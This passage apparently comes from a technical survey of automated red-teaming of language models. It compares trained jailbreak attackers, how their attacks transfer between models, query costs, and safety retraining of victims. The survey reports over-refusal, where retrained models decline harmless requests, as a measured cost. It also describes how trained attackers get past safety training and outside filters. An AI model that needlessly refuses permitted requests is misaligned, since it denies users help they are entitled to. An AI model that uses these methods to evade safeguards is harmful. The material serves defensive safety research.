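Reinforcement learning can need far fewer victim replies. He and colleagues trained their attacker for 130 steps, with eight conversations on each of four harmful requests per step, for a total of 4,160 conversations and at most 20,800 victim replies. They also replayed successful conversations with one turn removed to find out which turns mattered, which adds at most four replies per conversation. The total stays below 40,000, not counting the checks they ran during training. But their attacker trained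 on 520 specific requests, not broad policies, and they list greater variety of strategies as future work.

An outsider has to pay for these replies and wait for them. At one reply per second, 900,000 replies take more than ten days. With a limit of 10,000 requests a day they take 90 days, and the provider may update the model in the meantime, so that the attacker trains on replies from two different versions. The 180,000 prompts are all attempts to get forbidden content, so a provider that suspends accounts for repeated harmful requests could stop the work at any point. An outsider should therefore get the provider's agreement before starting.

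If a tester records error messages from a filter outside the model as refusals, the attacker will learn to get past the filter, which may have little to do with the model's safety training. Such a filter probably blocked most of the prompts to GPT-5 at medium reasoning.

The cost of queries also led Hu and colleagues to leave out some closed models. All their results on closed models, including the 99.5% on GPT-4o, come from the zero-shot attacker, so these results don't show how much fine-tuning would add on a closed model.

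### One victim, or attacking in general?

An attacker may do better after training because it has learned one victim's weaknesses, or because it has become better at attacking models in general. Testing it on a victim it wasn't trained against helps separate these explanations, because any improvement over an untrained attacker must then come from general skill.

In tests by He and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained attacker succeeded on 23.1% of behaviours, one trained against gpt-oss-20b on 56.0%, and one trained against Llama itself on 79.7%. So about 33 points of the 57-point gain were general and 24 were specific to Llama. The split was similar for the bandit that Zymet and colleagues transferred from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B.

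In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of small attacker against each of four victim models, then tested every attacker on all four. The table averages the results over three sets of harmful requests. The attacker had three tries per request, each a conversation of up to five turns.

| Trained on | Attacking Llama 3.1 8B | Attacking Gemma 2 9B | Attacking Qwen 2.5 7B | Attacking Mistral 7B |
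|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 71.2% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.3% | 77.8% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.5% | 67.6% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% | 40.2% | 85.3% | 94.3% |

Against Llama, the attacker trained on Llama beat the best of the other attackers by 14 points. Against Gemma, training on the victim itself gave an advantage of about seven points. Against Qwen and Mistral, the two easier victims, it gave practically no advantage, since an attacker trained on Gemma did just as well.

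Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on a more robust victim produces a more general attacker. Their attacker trained on Gemma averaged 84.6% on the other three victims, while the one trained on Mistral averaged 55.9%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because each average excludes the attacker's own training victim, which is a hard one for the Gemma attacker and an easy one for the Mistral attacker.

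Comparing attackers on the same victim supports the conclusion less strongly. The attacker trained on Mistral was by far the worst on both robust victims. But the attacker trained on Llama, one of those two robust victims, was the worst of the four on Mistral.

Training an attacker on several victim models at once may work better than choosing the right single victim. He et al. trained one attacker on both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 90.6% of HarmBench behaviours against Qwen 2.5 7B, which it had not trained on, compared with 87.8% for the attacker trained on Qwen itself. With five tries, the two-victim attacker reached 96.7% on GPT-4o and 93.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. He et al. had also removed a penalty for refusals from this attacker's reward, so the second training victim may not explain the whole improvement.

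*MJ (2026)* reports similar success for a multi-turn attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b. Without further training, it averaged about 98% success on both GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is too close to 100% to show whether training on those two models would help.

A weak attacker probably has more general skill to gain from training. *Climbing the Hill (2026)*, a study of prompt injection, trained an attacker with only four billion parameters. Before training, it failed completely on five of six victims and succeeded 0.2% of the time on the sixth when given ten tries. After training against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that wasn't among the six, it had some success on all of them. This attacker had to learn the basics of attacking, whereas Gemma 3 27B already succeeded with a fifth of its prompts before Hu and colleagues trained it. A larger part of Gemma's gain may therefore be specific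 to Llama, but Hu and colleagues didn't test the fine-tuned attacker on other model families.

### When the prompts don't transfer

A trained attacker can be useful against a new victim even if the prompts it wrote for earlier victims fail. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red, their prompt-injection attacker, against nine models with fixed weights. The attacks it found for each model did not always work on the other eight. The attacker had learned to probe each model and write an attack to suit it. A tester who only replayed its old prompts on a new model would underestimate the attacker.

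Wallace and colleagues also compared attackers trained against a fixed victim with attackers whose victim was trained at the same time to resist them. Those with a fixed victim did well against it but worse against others, and were more likely to suffer mode collapse. The paper doesn't show the data, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hu and colleagues also trained their attacker against one fixed victim, so it may have the same weakness.

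Adapting an attacker to one victim doesn't always make its prompts transfer less well to others. *Red-TTT (2026)* continues to train the attacker while it attacks a victim. Using 200 behaviours, the study sent the resulting prompts to other victims and compared them with the best prompts from an untrained attacker with the same budget.

Adapting the attacker to Llama 3 8B raised the share of behaviours on which its prompts worked against GPT-4.1-mini from 24.5% to 29.0%. Adapting it to gpt-oss-20b raised the share from 19.0% to 25.5%. Prompts written for Llama 3 8B worked on gpt-oss-20b for 7.5% of behaviours with either attacker.

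The two improvements are nine and 13 behaviours, so chance could explain part of them, but the result is still evidence against a large loss of transfer. In every case, at least 70% of the adapted attacker's behaviours failed on the new victim, so replaying prompts is a poor substitute for attacking that victim directly.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* took 2,679 successful injections written by people in a public competition and reran them on 15 models. Injections that had beaten robust models worked on many others, while those that had beaten vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable models. Injections that had beaten GPT-5 or Grok 4, which are fairly robust, succeeded more than 10% of the time on most other models, but only 1% to 5% of the time on Anthropic's Opus models.

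### Which attacker to use

A tester should run the zero-shot attacker first, because its prompts and the victim's replies are the training data for the fine-tuned one. The zero-shot attacker may be all the tester needs if the victim is weak or the attacker gets many tries. It also suits an outsider with a small query budget.

The zero-shot attacker is the safer choice for comparing several models, because an attacker fine-tuned on one of them will probably make that model look worse than the others. If the comparison has to include adaptive attacks, the tester should train a separate attacker on each model with the same budget.

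Fine-tuning is worthwhile when a developer can query its own model freely and that model refuses most zero-shot prompts. A developer who expects determined attackers to study the model also needs the fine-tuned result, since the zero-shot rate may greatly underestimate how often they would succeed. But fine-tuning needs enough successful attacks to learn from. With 20,000 prompts per policy, a developer needs a success rate of at least 10% to get 2,000 positive examples. If the rate is lower, the developer can train on easier policies or start with an attacker trained on another victim model.

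The fine-tuned attacker is also the better source of examples for safety training. At the measured rates, 20,000 prompts per policy yield about 9,700 successes from the attacker trained for all three aims and about 4,200 from the zero-shot attacker. The fine-tuned attacker's successes also cover more topics. For this purpose, a developer should choose the version trained for variety over the one with the highest success rate.

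## Retraining the victim on the attacks that were found

A round of attacks gives the developer thousands of prompts that drew harmful replies. In safety fine-tuning, the developer trains the victim to reply safely to these prompts. It is easy to get a model to refuse prompts in its training data, but the training must also make it refuse new attacks, without stopping it from helping a parent who asks about a poison their child has swallowed.

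### From successful prompts to training examples

The developer first removes near-copies and false successes from the collected prompts. Near-copies mostly waste space, but false successes can teach the victim to refuse harmless questions. If the judge wrongly flagged a good answer to a harmless question, the training data will pair that question with a refusal.

Each remaining prompt needs a safe reply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used the same one-sentence refusal for every prompt. Lee and colleagues had the victim write its own refusals by sending it each attack prompt with an instruction to refuse, and Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, did the same. Hu and colleagues used the safety prompt from Llama 2 to elicit the refusals. The training pairs omit the instruction, so the victim learns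 to refuse without it. The developer should run the judge on these replies too, because the victim may comply despite the instruction.

To keep the victim from refusing too often, the developer also trains it on ordinary conversations with helpful answers and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Hu and colleagues mention neither ordinary data nor a test of over-refusal when they describe their retraining, so their victim may have become safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

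Before training, the developer sets some attacks aside for testing. It is better to hold back whole behaviours or policies, and if possible all the prompts from one attack method, so that the victim has to generalise to do well on the test. A random split isn't enough, because an attacker writes many similar prompts and some would end up in both the training and test sets.

### Imitating refusals or rewarding safe replies

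The simplest training is supervised. For N attack prompts x, each with a safe reply z, it minimises

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(zᵢ|xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the victim gives to the whole reply. Each training step makes the words of the safe replies more likely. This is cheap. In one experiment by Yun and colleagues, training the attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and repeatedly retraining the victim along the way added 78 minutes. But the victim only imitates. If every safe reply in the data is a flat refusal, it won't learn when part of an answer would be fine.

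Supervised training also ignores the harmful replies that the attack collected. Direct preference optimisation, which Hu and colleagues used on their attacker, can use them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026) apply it to the victim, with a refusal as the preferred reply and a harmful reply to the same request as the rejected one. During training they also gradually switch off the neurons that the model's refusals depend on most, so that other parts of the network have to take over. They report that the resulting models better resist a broad range of black-box jailbreaks, although the training data contained none of those attacks.

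Reinforcement learning instead trains the victim on its own replies, using scores from a *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences. The reward model can score a *safe completion*, a reply that gives only the harmless part of an answer, higher than a flat refusal. For example, someone who asks about overdoses could get the warning signs and advice to call an ambulance. Supervised training can also teach safe completions, but someone has to produce examples first.

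The method is only as good as the reward model, though. If a harmful reply scores higher than a refusal, training will make the victim more harmful. Liang, Ma and colleagues, in *ARES*, therefore test the victim and its reward model together. Their attacker combines topics, personas, goals and tactics from a hand-written list into a prompt, then adds a harmful reply and a safe one. The tests reveal three kinds of failure:

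- The victim replies safely, but the reward model gives the attacker's harmful reply a high score.
- The victim replies harmfully, and the reward model gives that reply a low score.
- The victim replies harmfully, and the reward model gives that reply a high score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can correct harmful replies that the reward model scores low, but it would reinforce those with high scores. Liang and colleagues therefore first retrain the reward model to prefer the safe replies, then use it to train the victim on the prompts that had drawn harmful replies. Both stages include general helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent over-refusal.

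The victim was Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model. Retraining it on the attacks that were found raised the share of its HarmBench replies that the judge rated completely safe from 75% to 95%. Training on a general safety dataset of about 10,800 examples raised it only to 88%.

Repairing the reward model seems to help. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues left it unrepaired, and the HarmBench figure reached only 86%. That version used 3,000 attack prompts instead of the full method's 4,000, but the smaller number probably doesn't explain the gap, because the full method reached 91% with only 2,000.

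When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that exposed a vulnerability fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This share may include failures of the reward model alone, so it may not be the victim's attack success rate. The attacker could adjust how often it used each item on its list, but if the list stayed the same, the test provides little evidence about attacks that weren't on it.

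Neither Yun and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same prompts and victim. A developer without a good reward model should probably start with supervised training, since reinforcement learning with a bad reward model can make the victim worse.

### Closing one known gap

Training on a particular kind of attack can stop it almost completely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many models that refuse a harmful request will answer it when someone rewords it as a question about the past. They tested 100 behaviours with 20 rewordings each, and counted a behaviour as broken if any reply was harmful. Success rose from 1% with the plain request to 88% with the rewordings against GPT-4o, and from 0% to 74% against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

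They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 rewordings of 50 of the behaviours, each paired with the stock refusal, and tested it on the other 50. Every version had the same number of refusals in its training data, but the number of ordinary conversations varied. The table shows the approximate number of conversations each mix implies. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused.

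| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Behaviours broken | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The behaviours in the test were new to the model, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden topics. (The 74% appears to cover all 100 behaviours and the other rates only the 50 held back, but this difference can hardly account for such a large drop.) The model may still have learned something narrow. The results for the retrained versions cover only past-tense requests, although future-tense requests had also succeeded on 25% of behaviours against the original model.

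Other models in the study show that a model can resist one attack and still be vulnerable to another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took gradient-based attack strings that other researchers had developed on Vicuna and found that they succeeded on 47% of behaviours against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. By the same judge, past-tense rewording succeeded on 47% of behaviours against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues had trained another model, R2D2, specifically to resist gradient-based attacks, but it gave harmful replies to past-tense rewordings of 98% of the behaviours.

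### Training on varied attacks

Since a developer can't list every gap in advance, the training prompts have to cover many kinds of attack. To test how much the choice of attacker matters, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of Gemma 2B, each on 1,024 prompts from a different attacker. They then attacked each copy with prompts from all six attackers.

The paper's two-stage GFlowNet attacker succeeded with 85.2% of its prompts on the original model and 3.8% on a copy trained on that attacker's prompts. None of the other five attackers succeeded with more than 1.7% on that copy. On the copies trained on the other attackers' prompts, the two-stage attacker still succeeded with 81% to 92% of its prompts.

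The REINFORCE attacker, which had collapsed to nearly identical prompts, scored near-perfectly on the original model but zero on all six retrained copies, including those trained on other attackers' prompts. A developer who tested only with this attacker would have wrongly concluded that all six training sets worked perfectly.

### How Active Attacks finds more kinds of prompt

Even the two-stage attacker tends to settle on the easiest weaknesses to find. When Yun and colleagues trained one against Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all the example prompts they printed were variations on one privacy violation. The victim doesn't change during this training, so attacks on an easy weakness keep working and the training does little to push the attacker towards others.

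Active Attacks removes the reward by retraining the victim while the search is still going on. It works as follows:

1. Train the attacker against the current victim for 1,000 steps, and add every prompt that draws a sufficiently harmful reply to a shared pool.
2. Have the victim write refusals to the pooled prompts, and fine-tune it on them.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its own store of recent prompts, but keep the shared pool.
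4. Repeat until the attacker has trained for 5,000 steps in total. By then the victim has gone through four rounds of retraining.
5. Train a fresh attacker to imitate the prompts in the whole pool, sample 1,024 prompts from it, and use these to train the final victim.

Retraining the victim makes the old prompts fail, so the attacker can earn a reward only by finding new attacks. Resetting the attacker matters because one that has specialised in one kind of prompt rarely writes any other, so it would seldom find a different weakness. The attacker finds the easy weaknesses in the first rounds and the harder ones in later rounds.

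A victim retrained several times in a row might be influenced most by the attacks it was trained on last. Training the final victim on a sample from the whole pool corrects for this by mixing early and late attacks.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on four victims: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. For comparison, they trained copies of each victim on prompts from five other attackers. The *defence rate* is the share of attack prompts that the victim withstood, according to Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of the safety classifier from the policy tests. The table gives averages over the four victims.

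| Source of the training prompts | Defence against the same attacker | Defence against Active Attacks | Average over all six attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 11.3% | 39.6% |
| Untrained attacker shown examples | 99.3% | 17.3% | 52.3% |
| Attacker that imitates known harmful prompts | 99.3% | 23.3% | 55.8% |
| REINFORCE | 100.0% | 45.0% | 81.5% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 100.0% | 51.5% | 82.9% |
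| GFlowNet, two stages | 97.9% | 71.9% | 91.0% |
| Active Attacks | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

On average, the retrained victims withstood at least 97.9% of the prompts from the attacker that supplied their training data, so this test showed almost no difference between the six training sets. Against Active Attacks, the average defence rate ranged from 17.3% to 99.6%, depending on the training set.

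The averages in the last column make the untrained victims look safer than they were, because two of the six attackers were so weak that even the untrained victims withstood about 98% of their prompts. Without those two attackers, the untrained victims withstood 10.3% of prompts on average, compared with 86.7% after training on GFlowNet prompts and still 99.7% after training on Active Attacks prompts.

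### What the cross-test shows about diversity

Yun and colleagues also tested each of the two best methods against a victim trained on the other's prompts. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the victim trained on GFlowNet prompts, whereas GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the victim trained on Active Attacks prompts. They describe this as a more than 400-fold gain, but both figures are for Qwen alone. The appendix gives results for all four victims.

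| Victim | Active Attacks prompts on the GFlowNet-trained victim | GFlowNet prompts on the Active Attacks-trained victim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.3% | 0.3% |
| Average | 28.1% | 0.2% |

The advantage appears on every victim, but the ratio is a poor measure of its size because tiny changes in a denominator close to zero change the ratio enormously. The ratio is about 40 for Gemma and infinite for Llama. The 31.28% is also uncertain. Its standard deviation over three runs was 25.5 percentage points, so the victim trained on GFlowNet prompts must have done much better in some runs than in others.

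The advantage of the Active Attacks prompts most likely comes from their diversity. Size can't explain it, because all the training sets had 1,024 prompts. The strength of the individual prompts can't explain it either, because the Active Attacks prompts succeeded slightly less often on the untrained victims than the GFlowNet prompts did (88.8% versus 96.6%). A developer who chose training data by attack success rate alone would therefore have picked the worse set.

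The victims trained with Active Attacks also did better against attackers that neither method had trained on. They withstood 100% of the REINFORCE prompts and 99.3% of those from the novelty-rewarded attacker, compared with 93.4% and 83.6% for the victims trained on GFlowNet prompts.

The training data was also useful for other models. Yun and colleagues took the prompts found on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and trained nine other models on them, the largest with 70 billion parameters. All nine had defence rates above 97% against the attacks found on the small model. Most of the models trained on GFlowNet prompts had rates between 56% and 91%. A developer could therefore search for prompts on a small model to save money, but these results don't show whether the large models have weaknesses that the small one lacks.

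### Old attackers and the new victim

Every attacker had finished training before the developer's last step, and the appendix describes no further training after it. These defence rates, including the 99.7% average, therefore measure resistance to attackers that had not adapted to the final victim. In the table's last row, the 99.6% against Active Attacks comes from testing against the same attacker that supplied the training data.

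The method itself gives a reason for doubt, because it works by having a reset attacker find new weaknesses in a victim that has just gone through safety training, and in these experiments the attacker did so round after round. Diversity stopped rising after about five rounds, which could mean that few weaknesses were left or that the attacker, with 1.5 billion parameters, had reached its limit.

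The attack prompts were also short, at most 20 tokens, which rules out elaborate role-play and conversations over several turns. Replies stopped at 30 tokens, so the test would miss a victim that opens with a warning and then complies.

Yun and colleagues averaged the classifier's harm score over five replies to each prompt, and apparently counted the prompt as defended if the average was below 0.5. A prompt could therefore count as defended even if two of the five replies were clearly harmful. If each reply had a 30% chance of being harmful, an attacker with five independent tries would get at least one harmful reply 83% of the time.

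### Over-refusal and lost usefulness

Yun and colleagues tested one retrained victim, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Its scores changed by −0.6 to +3.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues ran the same six benchmarks on their retrained Gemma, and its scores changed by −1.1 to +0.5 points. Safety fine-tuning evidently didn't damage the models' general abilities much, at least at this scale.

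But these benchmarks can't detect over-refusal, because few of their questions sound dangerous. A model could solve every arithmetic problem and still refuse to explain how a common medicine interacts with alcohol. Neither study measured over-refusal, but the training could cause it. The successful attacks that Yun and colleagues print include two ordinary questions, one about treating an infectious disease and one about a country's laws against violence. The classifier counted the answers as harmful specialised advice. Learning to refuse such questions would raise a victim's defence rate but make it less useful.

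Studies that did measure over-refusal found that it depends heavily on the rest of the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got over-refusal rates from 6% to 61% with the same 394 refusals, depending on how many ordinary conversations they added. Liang and colleagues left out parts of their data to see what each contributed. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound unsafe. They measured general knowledge with the exam questions of MMLU, and safety with StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

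| Training data | Safe replies on StrongReject | Harmless requests refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 97% | 10% | 56% |
| Without general helpfulness data | 96% | 14% | 51% |
| Without examples against over-refusal | 99% | 19% | 54% |

Leaving out the training examples meant to prevent over-refusal produced the best safety score, but it nearly doubled the share of harmless requests the model refused. This version would have ranked first if only attack success had been measured.

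The choice of attack prompts also affects how often the retrained victim refuses harmless requests. Liang and colleagues trained four versions of the victim in the same way, each on 3,000 prompts from a different attack method. The versions refused between 9% and 19% of the harmless requests, and the one that refused the most of them was not the safest.

*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied seven jailbreak defences to seven models and measured safety, false refusals, and accuracy on 570 exam questions. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 29%. The paper counted answers in the wrong format as incorrect, so some of that drop may come from models failing to follow instructions rather than losing knowledge.

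Five of the seven defences filtered or altered the user's prompt without changing the model's weights, so the 29% isn't an estimate of the downside of safety fine-tuning. The two that used fine-tuning had the best overall balance of safety and usefulness, although their effect varied between models. For this ranking, Mai and colleagues gave equal weight to safety, accuracy and false refusals, so a developer with other priorities might rank the defences differently.

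Suppose the rates measured in the past-tense experiment carried over to a service that receives 10,000 harmless but sensitive requests for every 100 attackers, each of whom tries 20 past-tense rewordings of one harmful request. Raising the share of refusals in the training data from 2% to 5% would then stop 24 more attackers but refuse 1,600 more harmless requests. That may be worth it for requests about biological weapons, but probably not for petty vandalism. A developer should therefore measure the rates of successful attacks and refused harmless requests for each category of harm, and set the mix of training data for each category separately.

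## Attacking the retrained victim again

Hu and colleagues report that Jailbreak-Zero remains effective after a developer trains the victim to refuse the prompts the method found. Yun and colleagues found that their retrained victims withstood 99.7% of attacks. Both findings can be right because the two studies tested different senses in which an attack can "still work".

### Replayed, resampled and refitted

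The easiest test is to send the old successful prompts to the retrained victim unchanged. If these *replayed prompts* still work, the training has failed on its own examples or on very similar ones. The developer should then look for a fault in the training, such as harmful replies among the supposedly safe ones.

A *resampled attacker* is the original attacker model writing new prompts. If these succeed where replayed prompts fail, the victim has learned to refuse particular prompts but not the kinds of prompt this attacker writes. More varied training data should help.

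A *refitted attacker* has trained again on the retrained victim's replies. It may succeed even when the resampled attacker fails, because it can learn to exploit weaknesses that the old attacker never found. Another round of safety training may remove those weaknesses too, or the attacker may find others.

Some attackers adapt by reading the victim's replies and revising their prompts, without changing their weights. They have more information than a resampled attacker that doesn't see those replies, but unlike a refitted attacker, they haven't trained on the new victim.

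Attackers can usually adapt to a released model, since the developer has to commit to a version first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues cite the paper in warning that models can overfit to the attack patterns in a limited training set and remain vulnerable to adaptive attackers.

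### Jailbreak-Zero after two rounds of safety training

Hu and colleagues retrained their victim twice and attacked it after each round. For the zero-shot attacker, they sampled new attacks from the same Gemma 3 27B each time. They trained the fine-tuned attacker again on new data from each retrained victim. The topic count is the average number of topics per policy among the successful prompts.

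| | Before safety training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, zero-shot attacker | 21.1% | 17.5% | 13.7% |
| Success, fine-tuned attacker | 48.4% | 42.1% | 39.4% |
| Topics, zero-shot attacker | 196.1 | 182.3 | 165.3 |
| Topics, fine-tuned attacker | 321.0 | 302.3 | 306.3 |

Against the retrained victim, the zero-shot attacker kept 65% of its original success rate, and the fine-tuned attacker kept 81%. The fine-tuned attacker still lost more percentage points (9.0 against 7.4) because it started from a higher rate.

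Either way, the victim improved surprisingly little. Under the all-five rule, if every zero-shot prompt is equally likely to draw a harmful reply, that likelihood fell from 73% to 67%. If each prompt either always works or never does, the share of harmful replies fell from 21.1% to 13.7%.

Errors by the judge may hide some of the improvement. Reviewers rejected about 16% of supposed successes in the original policy tests. At that rate, false successes would make up 3.3 points of the 21.1% success rate before retraining. If the same 3.3 points remained after retraining, the real success rate fell from 17.8% to 10.4%, and the zero-shot attacker kept 58% of its success rate instead of 65%.

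The zero-shot attacker's successes also covered 16% fewer topics after two rounds, probably in part because there were fewer successes. The fine-tuned attacker lost only 5% of its topics, so refitting evidently didn't narrow its attacks to a few remaining weaknesses.

### What the two rounds leave open

The table can't show that fine-tuning made the attacker more persistent, because the two attackers differ in more than their original training. Only the fine-tuned one also learned from the retrained victims. To separate these effects, Hu and colleagues would have had to attack the retrained victims with new prompts from the first fine-tuned attacker, without refitting it. It might have done nearly as well as the refitted attacker or far worse.

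They also don't report whether the old prompts still worked. If many did, the modest improvement could be due to weak training. If almost none did, the victim had learned its training examples but not much beyond them.

The paper gives one figure per round and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Each figure is probably based on hundreds of thousands of prompts, so sampling error should be small, but a second training run could produce a noticeably different victim or attacker. The fine-tuned attacker's drop of 2.7 points in the second round may be within that variation. The paper also doesn't report any measure of over-refusal.

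Hu and colleagues also describe the victim inconsistently. They call it Llama 3 8B, but its starting rates are the same as those they report elsewhere for Llama 3.1 8B. One sentence in the published paper could mean that they made the victim safer by giving it a safety instruction during the test. Their preprint indicates that they used the instruction only to elicit refusals for training, which is more likely because the published paper also describes fine-tuning.

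It's less clear which attacker's prompts the victim trained on before it faced the fine-tuned attacker. Both versions first describe collecting prompts from the zero-shot attacker. The preprint then says that, for the fine-tuned test, the victim trained on prompts from "the attacker in the previous round", which could mean either the zero-shot or the fine-tuned attacker. If the prompts came from the zero-shot attacker, the victim had never trained on the fine-tuned attacker's prompts, and the 39.4% would be less surprising.

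### Every attacker against every victim

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison missing from the Jailbreak-Zero experiment. Its attacker and victim both started as Llama 3 8B. The victim had learned to follow instructions but had received no extra safety training. The attacker had learned from about 16,000 prompts, many written or rewritten by people, so it relied on human strategies from the start.

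In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the victim answered each five times. Llama Guard 2 judged the replies. Diao and colleagues then trained both models with DPO, pairing successful prompts with failed ones for the attacker and safe replies with harmful ones for the victim. Afterwards, they tested each of the four attacker versions against each of the four victim versions.

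| | Victim 0 | Victim 1 | Victim 2 | Victim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker 1 (last trained on victim 0) | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker 2 (last trained on victim 1) | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker 3 (last trained on victim 2) | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Victim 1 had trained on attacker 0's prompts. When attacker 0 wrote new ones, its success rate was 16.4%, down from 54.9%, so the training had generalised beyond the old prompts. But attacker 2, which had trained on victim 1's replies, succeeded 90.6% of the time. A developer who tested victim 1 only against new prompts from attacker 0 would have thought it was fairly safe.

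The same thing happened in the next round. Training the victim on attacker 1's prompts cut that attacker's success from 59.0% to 14.6%, but attacker 3, refitted to the new victim, reached 92.9%. Refitted attackers did slightly better against each successive victim, at 88.2%, 90.6% and 92.9%. Diao and colleagues didn't refit an attacker to victim 3, but attacker 3 succeeded against it 74.0% of the time without having trained on it.

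Some of the attackers' improvement was general, since success against GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't used in training, rose from 16% with attacker 0 to 66% with attacker 3. Each new attacker had trained longer and on a newer victim, so the grid doesn't show how much refitting alone helped. Llama Guard 2 also chose the training examples for both the attacker and the victim, and the later attackers may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

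### Fixed test prompts can hide the problem

On a fixed test of about 2,000 prompts from the same source as the attacker's training data, victim 3 gave harmful replies 7.0% of the time, down from 62.2% before the three rounds. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version Meta safety-trained, did so 5.5% of the time. But against attacker 3, victim 3 gave harmful replies 74.0% of the time and Meta's model 17.7%.

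That comparison is somewhat unfair to victim 3, because attacker 3 had trained on victim 3's predecessors and not on Meta's model. Diao and colleagues also found that Meta's model often refused harmless requests, while their own victims did not become more likely to refuse them. Still, the fixed test results did not suggest that the two models would fare so differently against this attacker.

An older study, *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023), shows a similar gap. The attacker and victim both started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The attacker learned to turn one successful prompt into similar ones, and the victim trained on those of its own answers that two reward models rated both safe and helpful. The table compares a fixed set of hand-written prompts with new prompts from the updated attacker.

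| Rounds | Fixed prompts | New prompts from the updated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.4% | not reported |
| 1 | 15.4% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 10.2% |

In the second round, harmful replies to the fixed prompts fell by a third, while the attacker became slightly more successful. After four rounds, the attacker still succeeded about twice as often as the fixed prompts.

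Even this may understate the remaining risk, because a low final success rate may partly reflect the limits of an attacker that imitates its earlier successes. According to the published algorithm, the attacker in each round had trained only on successes against the previous version of the victim. Ge and colleagues also found it hard to collect enough training data once the attack success rate fell to about 10%, and they suggest adding other attack methods or human testers.

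Human reviewers also found a smaller improvement than the reward model did. On the fixed prompts, the share of replies the reward model marked harmful fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, a relative drop of 85%. The share that people marked harmful fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a relative drop of 54%. The reward model's figure was higher than the human one before training and lower afterwards. Such a gap is a risk whenever the same judge selects the victim's training data and scores the result.

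Attack strings from the gradient method GCG drew the most harmful replies in the first round but lost much of their effect after the victim's first safety training. Ge and colleagues think the odd, often ungrammatical strings are easy for a model to recognise. A developer who tested the retrained victim with only these strings would judge it much safer than it is.

### Training attacker and victim together

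If attackers can recover after each round, a developer could try to train both sides continuously. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the victim, it answers the rewritten version. The attacker scores if the victim gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request, so the victim can't win by refusing everything.

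Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of this game. A reward model gives each exchange a score r between −1 and 1, with 0 for a plain refusal. The attacker π_A tries to make the average score low and the victim π_D tries to make it high:

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[ r(prompt, reply) ]

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The victim can always average 0 by refusing everything, so its average at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt drew a negative score, the attacker could push the average below 0 by sending only that prompt, and the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. So at equilibrium, no prompt draws a reply that the reward model scores below 0.

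This proof doesn't guarantee that a real trained model is safe. Training may stop far from equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and the reward model may score a harmful reply as safe. The proof also assumes an attacker that can find and write any prompt, but real attackers have limited skill.

The trained victims were tested with three outside attacks. PAIR, which also appeared in the earlier zero-shot comparisons, revises its prompt based on the victim's reply. AutoDAN optimises its prompts, and X-Teaming plans multi-turn conversations. The table shows attack success before and after the self-play training.

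| Victim | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
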